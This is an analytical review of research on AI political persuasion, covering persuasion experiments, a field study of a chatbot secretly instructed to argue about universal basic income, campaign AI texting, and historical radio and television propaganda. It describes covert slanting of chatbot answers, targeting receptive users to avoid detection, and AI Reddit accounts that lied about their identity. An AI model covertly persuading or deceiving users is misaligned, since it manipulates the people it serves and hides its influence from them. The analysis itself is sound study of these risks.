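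A campaign or a small state could afford this. Paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about $170,000 at the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed. But data showing which conversations changed people's minds is scarce. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in both studies, doesn't release most of the transcripts from the contests with human experts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A firm with a popular chatbot could collect similar data from its own users by asking them a few questions.

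These results weaken the premise that only a few parties control the best AI, at least for users. A party with an open-weight model can argue for any position without a supplier's permission. But a model that is nearly as good as the best may not be enough in a close contest, and one that matched GPT-4o in 2024 is well behind the best in 2026.

Suppliers still have an advantage in post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, and outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between them. A supplier could therefore make its model considerably more persuasive, perhaps by accident, without anyone else knowing how.

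The most persuasive combination of model, instructions, post-training and personalisation could shift people's opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

Personalisation made little difference in the British experiments, where the models had people's initial opinions, their reasons and nine facts such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Burtell and Woodside had expected personal data to be a source of persuasive power, which would favour platforms and states that spy on their citizens. These results don't rule out a larger advantage for an AI that has read years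 of someone's private messages.

AI may be more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. If conversation does work better, it favors parties whose systems people already talk to, such as the owners of popular chatbots.

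### How quickly opinions return

After a month, about a third of the effect remained in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 British experiments.

The effects had mostly faded in the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the contests with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about donating were no more generous with a new £1 bonus four and a half months later.

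The decay seems to slow down. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 60% a month, practically nothing would have been left after ten months. So a conversation may leave a small lasting change along with a larger temporary one, although this inference relies on comparing different studies and models. The 1.9 points also make it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

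Persuasion that fades quickly is a smaller problem for an election campaign, which can talk to people in the last week, than for a ruler who needs support all year. A controller that wants lasting influence has to keep reaching people. Experiments with one conversation can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether people would get tired of them and stop listening.

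### When people suspect bias

A controller with known political aims might lose influence because people distrust its chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds over three rounds of messages.

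Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. All the information was true. Altman had given money to both sides, so the researchers could show Democrats his links with Trump and Republicans his links with Democrats.

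Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned the belief dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more.

A chatbot keeps almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect when people think it is on the other political side. The loss still matters, because a partisan controller gains most by converting opponents, who are the people who will distrust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems to favour their own party.

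A message that AI systems may be biased in some unspecified way made no difference in their experiment. But in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a different general warning cut persuasion by about 46%. They told participants that people can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present only one side. Also telling them which side the AI would take had no significant further effect.

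The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general message described biases that remain despite the developers' efforts, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described deliberate persuasion. People may forgive unintended bias more easily than a hidden motive. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that merely learning a message comes from an AI doesn't put people off.

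This gives a controller a reason to hide its influence, since a slant that nobody suspects avoids the penalty. A private firm in a democracy can't easily prevent journalists and competitors from exposing its slant. An autocratic state can silence them, but its citizens may already assume that the state controls the chatbot. These experiments took place in the United States, so they don't show how people would respond in an autocracy.

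The warnings also helped people hold on to beliefs that most economists consider mistaken, even though ChatGPT had corrected them. A politician whose claims a chatbot keeps correcting could get a similar result by telling supporters that the chatbot is biased against them.

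## Field experiments and real campaigns: how much of the effect survives

A firm that wants to avoid distrust can try to keep its persuasion hidden. Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well this works in the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After at least four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

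- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people got the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also got the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the experiment they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, then add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation. This went on for eight weeks. The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

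| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points, for or against $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the hidden persuasion. The effect of the hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero when measured in standard deviations, and indistinguishable from zero when measured in percentage points.

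The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. Judging by its margins of error, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.045 standard deviations, or about 3.4 percentage points on the yes-or-no measure. It could easily have missed a 2-point shift, which would decide many elections.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot mentioned UBI in only 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic partly because it is relevant to so many everyday subjects. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money and work. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen at least one mention.

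Other issues would have given the chatbot even fewer openings. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, its average effect on those who heard the argument was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So low exposure reduced the effect by a factor of about two, and the weakness of the arguments people did hear reduced it by a further factor of about five.

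In a typical conversation where UBI came up, the chatbot wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had discussed a relevant subject within a day of that survey, it was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random sample, so this is only weak evidence of fading.

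Secrecy alone doesn't seem to make persuasion fail. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account. The hidden argument moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it had practically disappeared.

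Shopping is another case where the user supplies the topic. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. When the chatbot was free to promote sponsored books, 61% picked one, substantially more than when the researchers only placed such books among the options. The result suggests that a slanted answer to a user's question persuades people much more than a political aside in a conversation about something else, although people care less about which e-book they get than about who governs them.

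### How close this comes to a firm steering its product

Like Velez and colleagues, a firm could add a few lines to its chatbot's system prompt without telling anyone, and people would go on using the chatbot for recipes and work emails. The study's topic is also realistic, because AI developers have an interest in how society responds to job losses from AI. Sam Altman, for instance, chairs a non-profit that studies guaranteed incomes.

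The experiment also measured what a firm might lose by using hidden persuasion. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Each difference was 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They trusted the chatbot as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week, so the number of messages doesn't show whether customers would have left.

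Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas. The payments and suggested questions also created more opportunities to persuade. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them warier.

A determined firm could also do more than the researchers did. It could post-train the model to be more persuasive, choose which sources the chatbot reads, or continue for years. It might also have a better model. Most participants used only the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% ever chose Claude Sonnet 5, which was also available. In a separate test of single conversations about UBI, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5.

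The experiment is good evidence that brief hidden remarks about one policy have little effect over eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about a firm that slants its answers when users bring up politics themselves. How much that case matters depends on how many people ask.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports on another Pew survey, of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, in which 8%, or roughly one chatbot user in six, said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections.

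Conversation records give lower figures. In one week of late September 2026, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But these are shares of conversations, and heavy chatbot users have many conversations. Someone who asks about the election in only one of 200 conversations, or 0.5%, may still follow the answer.

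Political use also rises sharply just before people vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American Claude conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The election share had therefore risen about tenfold in six weeks. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a smaller rise in the spring, when primary elections increased the share of political conversations by about 20% in the states that held them. This timing helps anyone who controls a chatbot, because persuasion has little time to fade before the vote.

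Claude's users may not be typical, since Epoch AI's surveys in March and April 2026 found that only 3% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini might behave differently.

The effect also depends on who asks chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues expect these people to be unusually interested in politics, and such people are hard to persuade. A commenter on the Free Systems analysis argues instead that voters ask about things they are unsure of, so the answers may affect them more.

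The commenter's point seems stronger for obscure contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California Democrat, overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor, who uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best matched his values. An adviser in that position has a lot of influence, whether or not anyone intends it. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

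### From individual users to an electorate

Suppose a country holds a referendum on UBI, and 30% of the electorate uses Northlight's chatbot. If the chatbot shifts its users' votes as far as the experiment shifted opinions, the overall result moves by

- 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 percentage points with hidden persuasion, or
- 0.3 × 21 = 6.3 points if every user has one open conversation.

The first number would matter only in a very close vote, while the second would reverse a 56–44 result. Both are probably too high as estimates of votes, because they rest on generous assumptions:

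- **Every user is on the other side.** The experiment's chatbot argued against each person's own view. Northlight would argue for one side, and many of its users would already agree. If half did and the chatbot had no effect on them, the shifts would fall to about 0.15 and 3.2 points.
- **Everyone uses the chatbot as much as the participants did.** People who open it once a month would hear almost nothing about UBI.
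- **Opinions don't return before the vote.** The researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. In the earlier survey experiments, about 60% of the effect had disappeared after a month.
- **Nobody answers.** Voters also hear from opponents, friends and perhaps a rival's chatbot.
- **Votes move as easily as survey answers.** People would probably think harder about a real referendum, and candidates they have known for years are harder to change their minds about than UBI.
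- **Users turn out like other voters and don't leave.** The chatbot gains nothing from persuading people who stay at home or cancel their subscriptions.

However, Northlight might achieve more than 0.3 points with other methods. Even for the method tested, the true effect could plausibly be as high as 3.7 points, which would give 0.3 × 3.7, or about 1.1 points overall.

The larger figure is less realistic because Northlight can't make every user sit through an argument. It could try to persuade those who ask about the vote. If 8% of adults ask, as in the Pew survey, and all of them use Northlight's chatbot, it could gain at most 0.08 × 21, or about 1.7 points. It would gain less in a race between famous candidates. About 1 in 25 people changed their voting intention in the American election experiment, so the same calculation gives 0.08 × 4, or about 0.3 points.

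### AI in election campaigns

A campaign that doesn't own a chatbot has to find its own audience. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) therefore separate getting a message to voters from getting them to accept it. Simon reports their estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Persuading 10,000 voters would then cost $480,000 to $750,000 instead of $1 million, which is a useful saving but wouldn't transform politics.

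The Social Science Research Council lists four candidates who used AI publicly in the 2024 American elections. Three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature phoned people using a synthetic voice. All four got a lot of press coverage but lost. OpenAI suspended the chatbots of two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's returned using another company's model. A supplier can therefore stop a campaign from using the supplier's own model, but not from switching to another company's.

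By the 2026 midterms, campaigns were using AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions, and that the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Some of these systems only record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", used one of these systems.

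Few voters replied to the campaigns' texts. One campaign got answers from 1.7% of the people it texted, and 10–20% of those who answered stayed engaged for an hour or more, according to CBS News figures cited by Tadepalli. In a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million people whom its backers had identified as undecided, and a little over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded, Wisconsin Public Radio reports. A partner in an AI texting firm, who has a commercial interest in the figure, puts the usual response rate at 5–10% in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

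If all 10,000 people in Wisconsin had had a conversation as persuasive as those in the American election experiment, about 400 of them (1 in 25) would have changed their vote. If the conversations had been as effective as the open ones about UBI, 2,100 would have. Either number is small compared with the 1.1 million texts, but enough to decide a very close race.

None of these figures measures an effect on votes. Reply rates show how many people a campaign reached, and the people who reply may already be supporters. Only a field experiment could show whether the texts persuaded anyone.

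Campaigns can also try to influence chatbots they don't control. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have started publishing more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. If this works, the people who are best at writing for a chatbot will gain some of the influence over its answers.

### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, the results should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and that about 90% of this came from Republicans, who lost heavily. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by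 about four points in key races. He adds that foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT have attracted hardly any real readers.

The argument about the midterms is weaker than it looks. AI may make advertisements cheaper without making them more persuasive, and advertisements tell us little about conversations, where AI did so well in experiments. An election result also has many causes. If AI had gained Republicans half a point, an error of four points in the other direction would have hidden it.

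Tadepalli's explanation for the gap is more convincing. He notes that experiments guarantee participants' attention, and suspects that people who volunteer for such conversations don't hold their views very strongly. Simon agrees that attention is hard to get, and thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder. He expects these obstacles to limit good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as bad ones. The UBI experiment supports them both on attention, though it also shows that exposure isn't enough if the message is only a sentence or two.

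Linch also gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, but he describes a case where AI was more persuasive in a real setting than in a test. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's human users. The same model, GPT-4o, had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated its arguments. Lying may partly explain the difference, since one of the accounts pretended to be a rape victim. But people who post on this forum are asking for arguments, so getting their attention was no obstacle there either.

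One reply to the sceptics is that political use of AI is so recent that evidence from 2024 or 2026 may be a poor guide to 2028. Convos, a company that helped build the Wisconsin assistant, told WNYC that it had worked on 10 campaigns in its first year and hoped for more than 100 in its second. Anthropic says more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier American election. But this reply becomes weaker with each election that passes without a measurable effect.

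Another reply is that the most effective uses may be secret. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to neglect data and digital advertising, and that its heavy use of both, including its work with Cambridge Analytica, became known only afterwards. The most important uses of AI in 2026 may likewise stay unknown until 2027 or later. This is possible, but the same argument could explain away any lack of evidence, and Cambridge Analytica became famous even though no one had shown that it changed the result.

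Secrecy is also harder for an AI supplier than for a campaign. Velez and colleagues point out that a supplier's hidden slant has to appear in what its chatbot writes, so outsiders can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. Outsiders can't check a campaign's private text messages this way.

The last reply is that small shifts can decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues accept. A shift of 0.3 percentage points would also be very hard to detect. A researcher would need about 870,000 people to have an 80% chance of finding it in a simple comparison of two equal groups in an evenly divided electorate. Few academics could afford a study that large, but a firm with hundreds of millions of users could easily run one, so it might be the only one to know how much influence it had.

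## Historical evidence: what control of radio and television did to politics

Researchers can look for very small shifts in real elections by comparing official vote counts in areas that could receive a radio or television station with counts in areas that could not. Radio and television have also had different controllers, and enough time has passed to see who ended up with power.

Conservatives are more likely to choose a conservative channel, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading. Economists instead look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to politics determines who can receive a broadcast. For example, a hill may block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. If the two villages voted alike before the broadcasts began and differently afterwards, the broadcasts probably caused the difference. This method can underestimate a broadcast's influence,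 because listeners talk to people in areas without reception, and newspapers there may print the same speeches.

Worries about persuasive technology have exceeded the evidence before. In the 1930s, Hitler and Mussolini's apparently effective use of radio led scholars to start measuring its influence. According to *The Political Economy of Mass Media* (Prat and Strömberg, 2011), the first large studies found that radio and newspapers had little effect on how people voted and mostly strengthened views they already held. Experiments with propaganda films also failed to indoctrinate viewers. Natural experiments have since found larger effects, including in Germany.

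### German radio under two governments

German radio was deliberately apolitical until 1929, when the government began to broadcast political news and speeches that favoured its own side. The government kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. On 30 January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the radio. He had never been allowed to speak on it before, and he spoke 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

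In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) predicted radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the terrain and the position and power of the transmitters. Because transmitters stood in or near big cities, the researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion and earlier votes. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when radio carried no politics, and found that reception made no difference to the Nazi vote.

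In 1930, each additional percentage point of households predicted to have a radio subscription reduced the Nazis' gain by 0.217 points. The predicted share averaged 18.76% across districts, so radio reduced the Nazi vote by 0.217 × 18.76, or about 4.1 points. They won 18.2% and would have won 22.3% without radio. A change in who controlled radio reversed this effect within weeks. By the same calculation, radio added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote in March 1933, bringing it to 43.9%.

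Radio seems to have done more to increase party membership. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio accounted for 58% of the people who joined in the first months of Nazi control. Some of them may have joined to be on the winning side rather than because they had come to agree with the party.

In the later 1930s, Nazi radio propaganda worked in some towns and backfired in others. Adena and colleagues counted anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in signal strength raised both by about a fifth. But the same increase reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45% in towns that had a Jewish community in the 14th century and no pogrom during the Black Death, which suggests a weaker tradition of anti-Semitism there.

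Adena and colleagues attribute the backfire to listeners who knew the propaganda was false and came to think worse of the regime. The backfire also suggests that radio changed what people believed. If it had only shown them that they could persecute Jews without punishment, it should not have made anyone less willing to do so.

Hitler gained control of German radio by becoming chancellor, and did not owe his appointment to it. The Nazi vote had fallen from 37.3% to 33.1% between July and November 1932, and President Hindenburg appointed him after negotiations that were supposed to restrain the Nazis. The previous government had already made radio easier for the government to use by putting the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry in 1932 and ordering them to give ministers an hour of airtime a day.

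Even with radio, the Nazis did not win a majority in March 1933. Before the election, they had suspended civil liberties by decree and arrested the Communist leaders. With the votes of two other parties, they then passed a law that let Hitler's government rule without parliament. By the summer they had banned every other party, closed the independent newspapers and abolished the trade unions. They would still have been the largest party without the 2.9 points, so police powers and the cooperation of other politicians probably mattered more than broadcasting.

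### Independent television in Russia and Peru

The largest effect on votes comes from a channel that opposed the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) examines Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

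NTV was independent but not neutral. Its owner, the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, had political aims, and its coverage favored the opposition. In 2001 Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took it over. NTV's ability to move almost a tenth of the vote did not protect its private owner from a state that could use prosecutors and debts against him.

Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru paid news outlets for their silence, as in Besley and Prat's model of capture. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes records kept by Fujimori's security chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, that link payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers with neutral or favourable coverage. Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a small cable channel. In 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a member of Congress, and Fujimori's government collapsed within months. One independent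 outlet was enough in this case, but it had video evidence that was hard to dismiss.

### Fox News and the price of slant

Rupert Murdoch launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996. Most American towns had a single cable company with room for a limited number of channels, so Fox had to persuade each company to carry it, often in place of another channel, and some signed earlier than others. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia. Often one town had Fox News and a neighbouring town didn't, simply because they had different cable companies.

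DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared the change in the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News was available. Most households did not yet have the channel, so this came to about 200,000 votes nationwide. That was still probably enough to decide the election, because George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox News hardly covered, which suggests that the channel changed people's political outlook as well as their opinion of Bush.

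Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) later found in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News had it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Their own method uses Fox News's channel number. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than number 65, and Fox's number depended largely on which ones were free when a cable company added it. A number one standard deviation lower led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes a week, and raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among those who watched more as a result. Satellite subscribers, who saw a national list of channels, did not watch more Fox News in places where it had a low number on cable. Cable companies therefore don't seem to have given it lower numbers where people already liked it.

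Martin and Yurukoglu also built a model in which people's views gradually move towards those of the channels they watch. Someone who watches a channel for an hour a week moves about 5% of the way in a year. They estimate that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The estimated effect grew as the channel gained viewers and moved to the right.

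The estimate for 2008 is hard to believe. John McCain lost that election by about 7 points. If Fox News added 6.34 points to his share of the vote, he would have lost by about 20 without it, a bigger loss than Walter Mondale's to Ronald Reagan in 1984. The model also holds the other channels' politics fixed and does not account for anything Democrats might have done differently. It is better evidence that influence can build up over years than of the size of that influence.

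The model also implies that Fox News's slant reduced its audience. In 2008, the average person watched about 60 minutes of Fox News a week, and would have watched about 35 minutes more if the channel had been more centrist. This doesn't prove that Murdoch gave up profit for politics, because advertisers and cable companies may pay more for a distinctive channel. A more extreme channel also drives away liberal viewers it might have converted, and by 2008 Fox was slightly to the right of the position that would have won Republicans the most votes.

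A single owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC who cared only about votes could have moved the 2008 result by 28.9 points, measured between the best possible outcomes for each party. The figures for separate owners were 18.6 points for CNN, 15.7 for Fox News and 5.6 for MSNBC, a total of 39.9. A joint owner would thus have more power than any separate owner but less than the sum, probably because the channels share viewers and an owner can win each viewer's vote only once. By Prat's index, however, combined power exceeds the sum.

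### Influence without political news

Silvio Berlusconi's television channels influenced Italian elections even though they began with no news. They spread across Italy in the early 1980s, showing films, soap operas and quiz shows, and reached some towns years before others. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that the early towns favored Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994. Nearly everyone could watch his channels by then, but the party still did roughly 1 percentage point better in the towns that had received them early. The advantage lasted for five elections.

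The effect came mainly from people who had been very young or already old when the channels arrived, the two groups that watched most. People who had watched as children later scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests and took less part in civic life. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple populist language. If so, he gained votes from a change in his audience that he may not have planned. Apolitical radio in Germany had no such effect on the 1928 election, but radio there was less than five years old.

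People who can get political news don't always look at it. In a randomised experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of the students never used the access, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news for a few months, partly through quizzes with prizes. These students kept reading it after the prizes stopped. They learned more about censored events, trusted the government less and were more pessimistic about China's economy. But they passed little of what they learned on to their roommates. A censor can therefore leave gaps in its controls without much danger, as long as few people are curious about uncensored news.

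### How easily audiences changed their votes

The broadcasts' effects on votes depend on how many people heard them, so they are a poor guide to how persuasive the broadcasts were. Economists measure persuasiveness with the persuasion rate, which is the share of people the message won over among those in the audience who were not already convinced.

| Broadcast | Controller | Message | Persuasion rate |
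|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, September 1930 | Democratic government | Don't vote for extremists | 37% |
| German radio, March 1933 | Nazi government | Vote for the Nazis | 10% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Private owner | Don't vote for the government party | 65% |
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Private owner | Vote Republican | 3–28% |

The first three rates come from Adena and colleagues and the last from DellaVigna and Kaplan, and all are rough. The German figures assume four voters per radio subscription. The rate for Fox News is 3–8% if its audience is counted as everyone who remembers watching in the past week, and 11–28% if it is counted as only those who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. Martin and Yurukoglu's model gives 58% for the same year.

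The table doesn't show that democrats were better propagandists. Its two highest rates are for messages against a party, which are easier to follow than messages in favour of one because a voter can choose any other party or stay at home. The Nazis' first campaign was also at a disadvantage because it was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

Competing channels seem to reduce a broadcaster's political influence. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller Fox News effect in towns with more cable channels. NTV's large effect fits this pattern, since viewers had no other national channel that was independent of the government. But Russia in 1999 differed from the United States in many other ways, including weaker party loyalties, so the comparison between American towns is better evidence.

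The studies disagree about who is easiest to persuade. Nazi propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards it. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, three more minutes of Fox News a week made a typical Democrat in 2008 about 1 percentage point more likely to vote Republican, and a typical Republican only 0.4 points more likely. This difference between the studies is partly because most Republicans were going to vote Republican anyway, whereas few Germans were already denouncing their neighbours. The model also assumes that everyone who watches moves towards the channel, so it could not have detected a backfire like the one in Germany.

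None of these broadcasters kept power through broadcasting alone. Republicans lost the presidency in 2008, when the estimated effect of Fox News was largest. Berlusconi lost the elections of 1996 and 2006 while he owned Italy's biggest private channels. Neither the Republicans nor Berlusconi could ban the opposition or close hostile newspapers, as the Nazis could. After the summer of 1933, the Nazis no longer needed to win a contested election.

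### Is AI a stronger or weaker medium?

Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer objections. About 4% of Americans changed their voting intention after one conversation with a chatbot, which is within the 3–8% range for Fox News under the broader audience measure. But the Fox News figures reflect votes cast, and some viewers had been watching for up to four years, whereas most of the conversation's effect faded within a month. A conversation may therefore persuade people faster than television did, but with less lasting results unless the chatbot repeats it.

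A chatbot can also say different things to different people. German radio sent the same message to towns where it would work and towns where it would backfire, and Fox News can't become more conservative for some viewers without annoying others. An AI supplier could slant its answers only for people who seemed receptive and give everyone else neutral ones, which might avoid much of the backlash and lose few customers. Experiments have found little benefit from adapting an argument to a person's age or party, but deciding whom to slant answers for is simpler. The supplier would still risk exposure if users compared their answers.

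On the other hand, broadcasters chose the subject. Germans bought radios mainly for music, sport and entertainment, and heard political speeches because stations aired them. A chatbot's user normally decides what to talk about, so the chatbot that covertly tried to persuade users in the experiment on universal basic income had few chances to do so.

Radio frequencies and cable slots were also scarce, so each broadcaster that held one kept another out. Anyone with a phone can reach several chatbots, and a new supplier doesn't have to displace an old one. This makes it harder for one company to shut out its rivals, but it also takes a means of control away from governments. Democracies limited how many stations one owner could have, and Prat notes that such rules kept the three big American networks from merging. He adds that the rules apply only to older media, so they would not have stopped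 Facebook from buying Fox News.

Being able to switch protects people only if they do it. The students in Beijing could use the uncensored internet for free but mostly ignored it, and American viewers watched a channel less because it was further down the list. Belmar's assistant would have an advantage like that of a channel near the top of the list, because it comes free with every phone subscription. Customers could install another assistant in a minute, but many would probably never see a reason to.

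## Private firms: what the owners of chatbots and platforms have done

A broadcaster influences politics by choosing what to air. A firm that runs a chatbot has more ways to influence politics, and outsiders can see fewer of them.

A firm can begin shaping its chatbot's political answers in post-training. Usually people rank several of the model's answers to the same question, following rules the firm has written, and the firm then trains the model to produce answers like those ranked highest. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that writing these rules means deciding which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion, and how to treat a user who disagrees with the model. Later the firm can add a system prompt, block some questions before they reach the model, or change an answer before it reaches the user. It can also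 influence which websites the chatbot searches and cites. If it owns a social network, it can decide which posts people see first.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but changes to post-training usually arrive with a new version of the model. System prompts are also easier to discover, because users can often get a chatbot to repeat its prompt. Otherwise, outsiders mostly have to judge a model by its answers, and they usually can't tell which step produced them.

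### Rules for political answers

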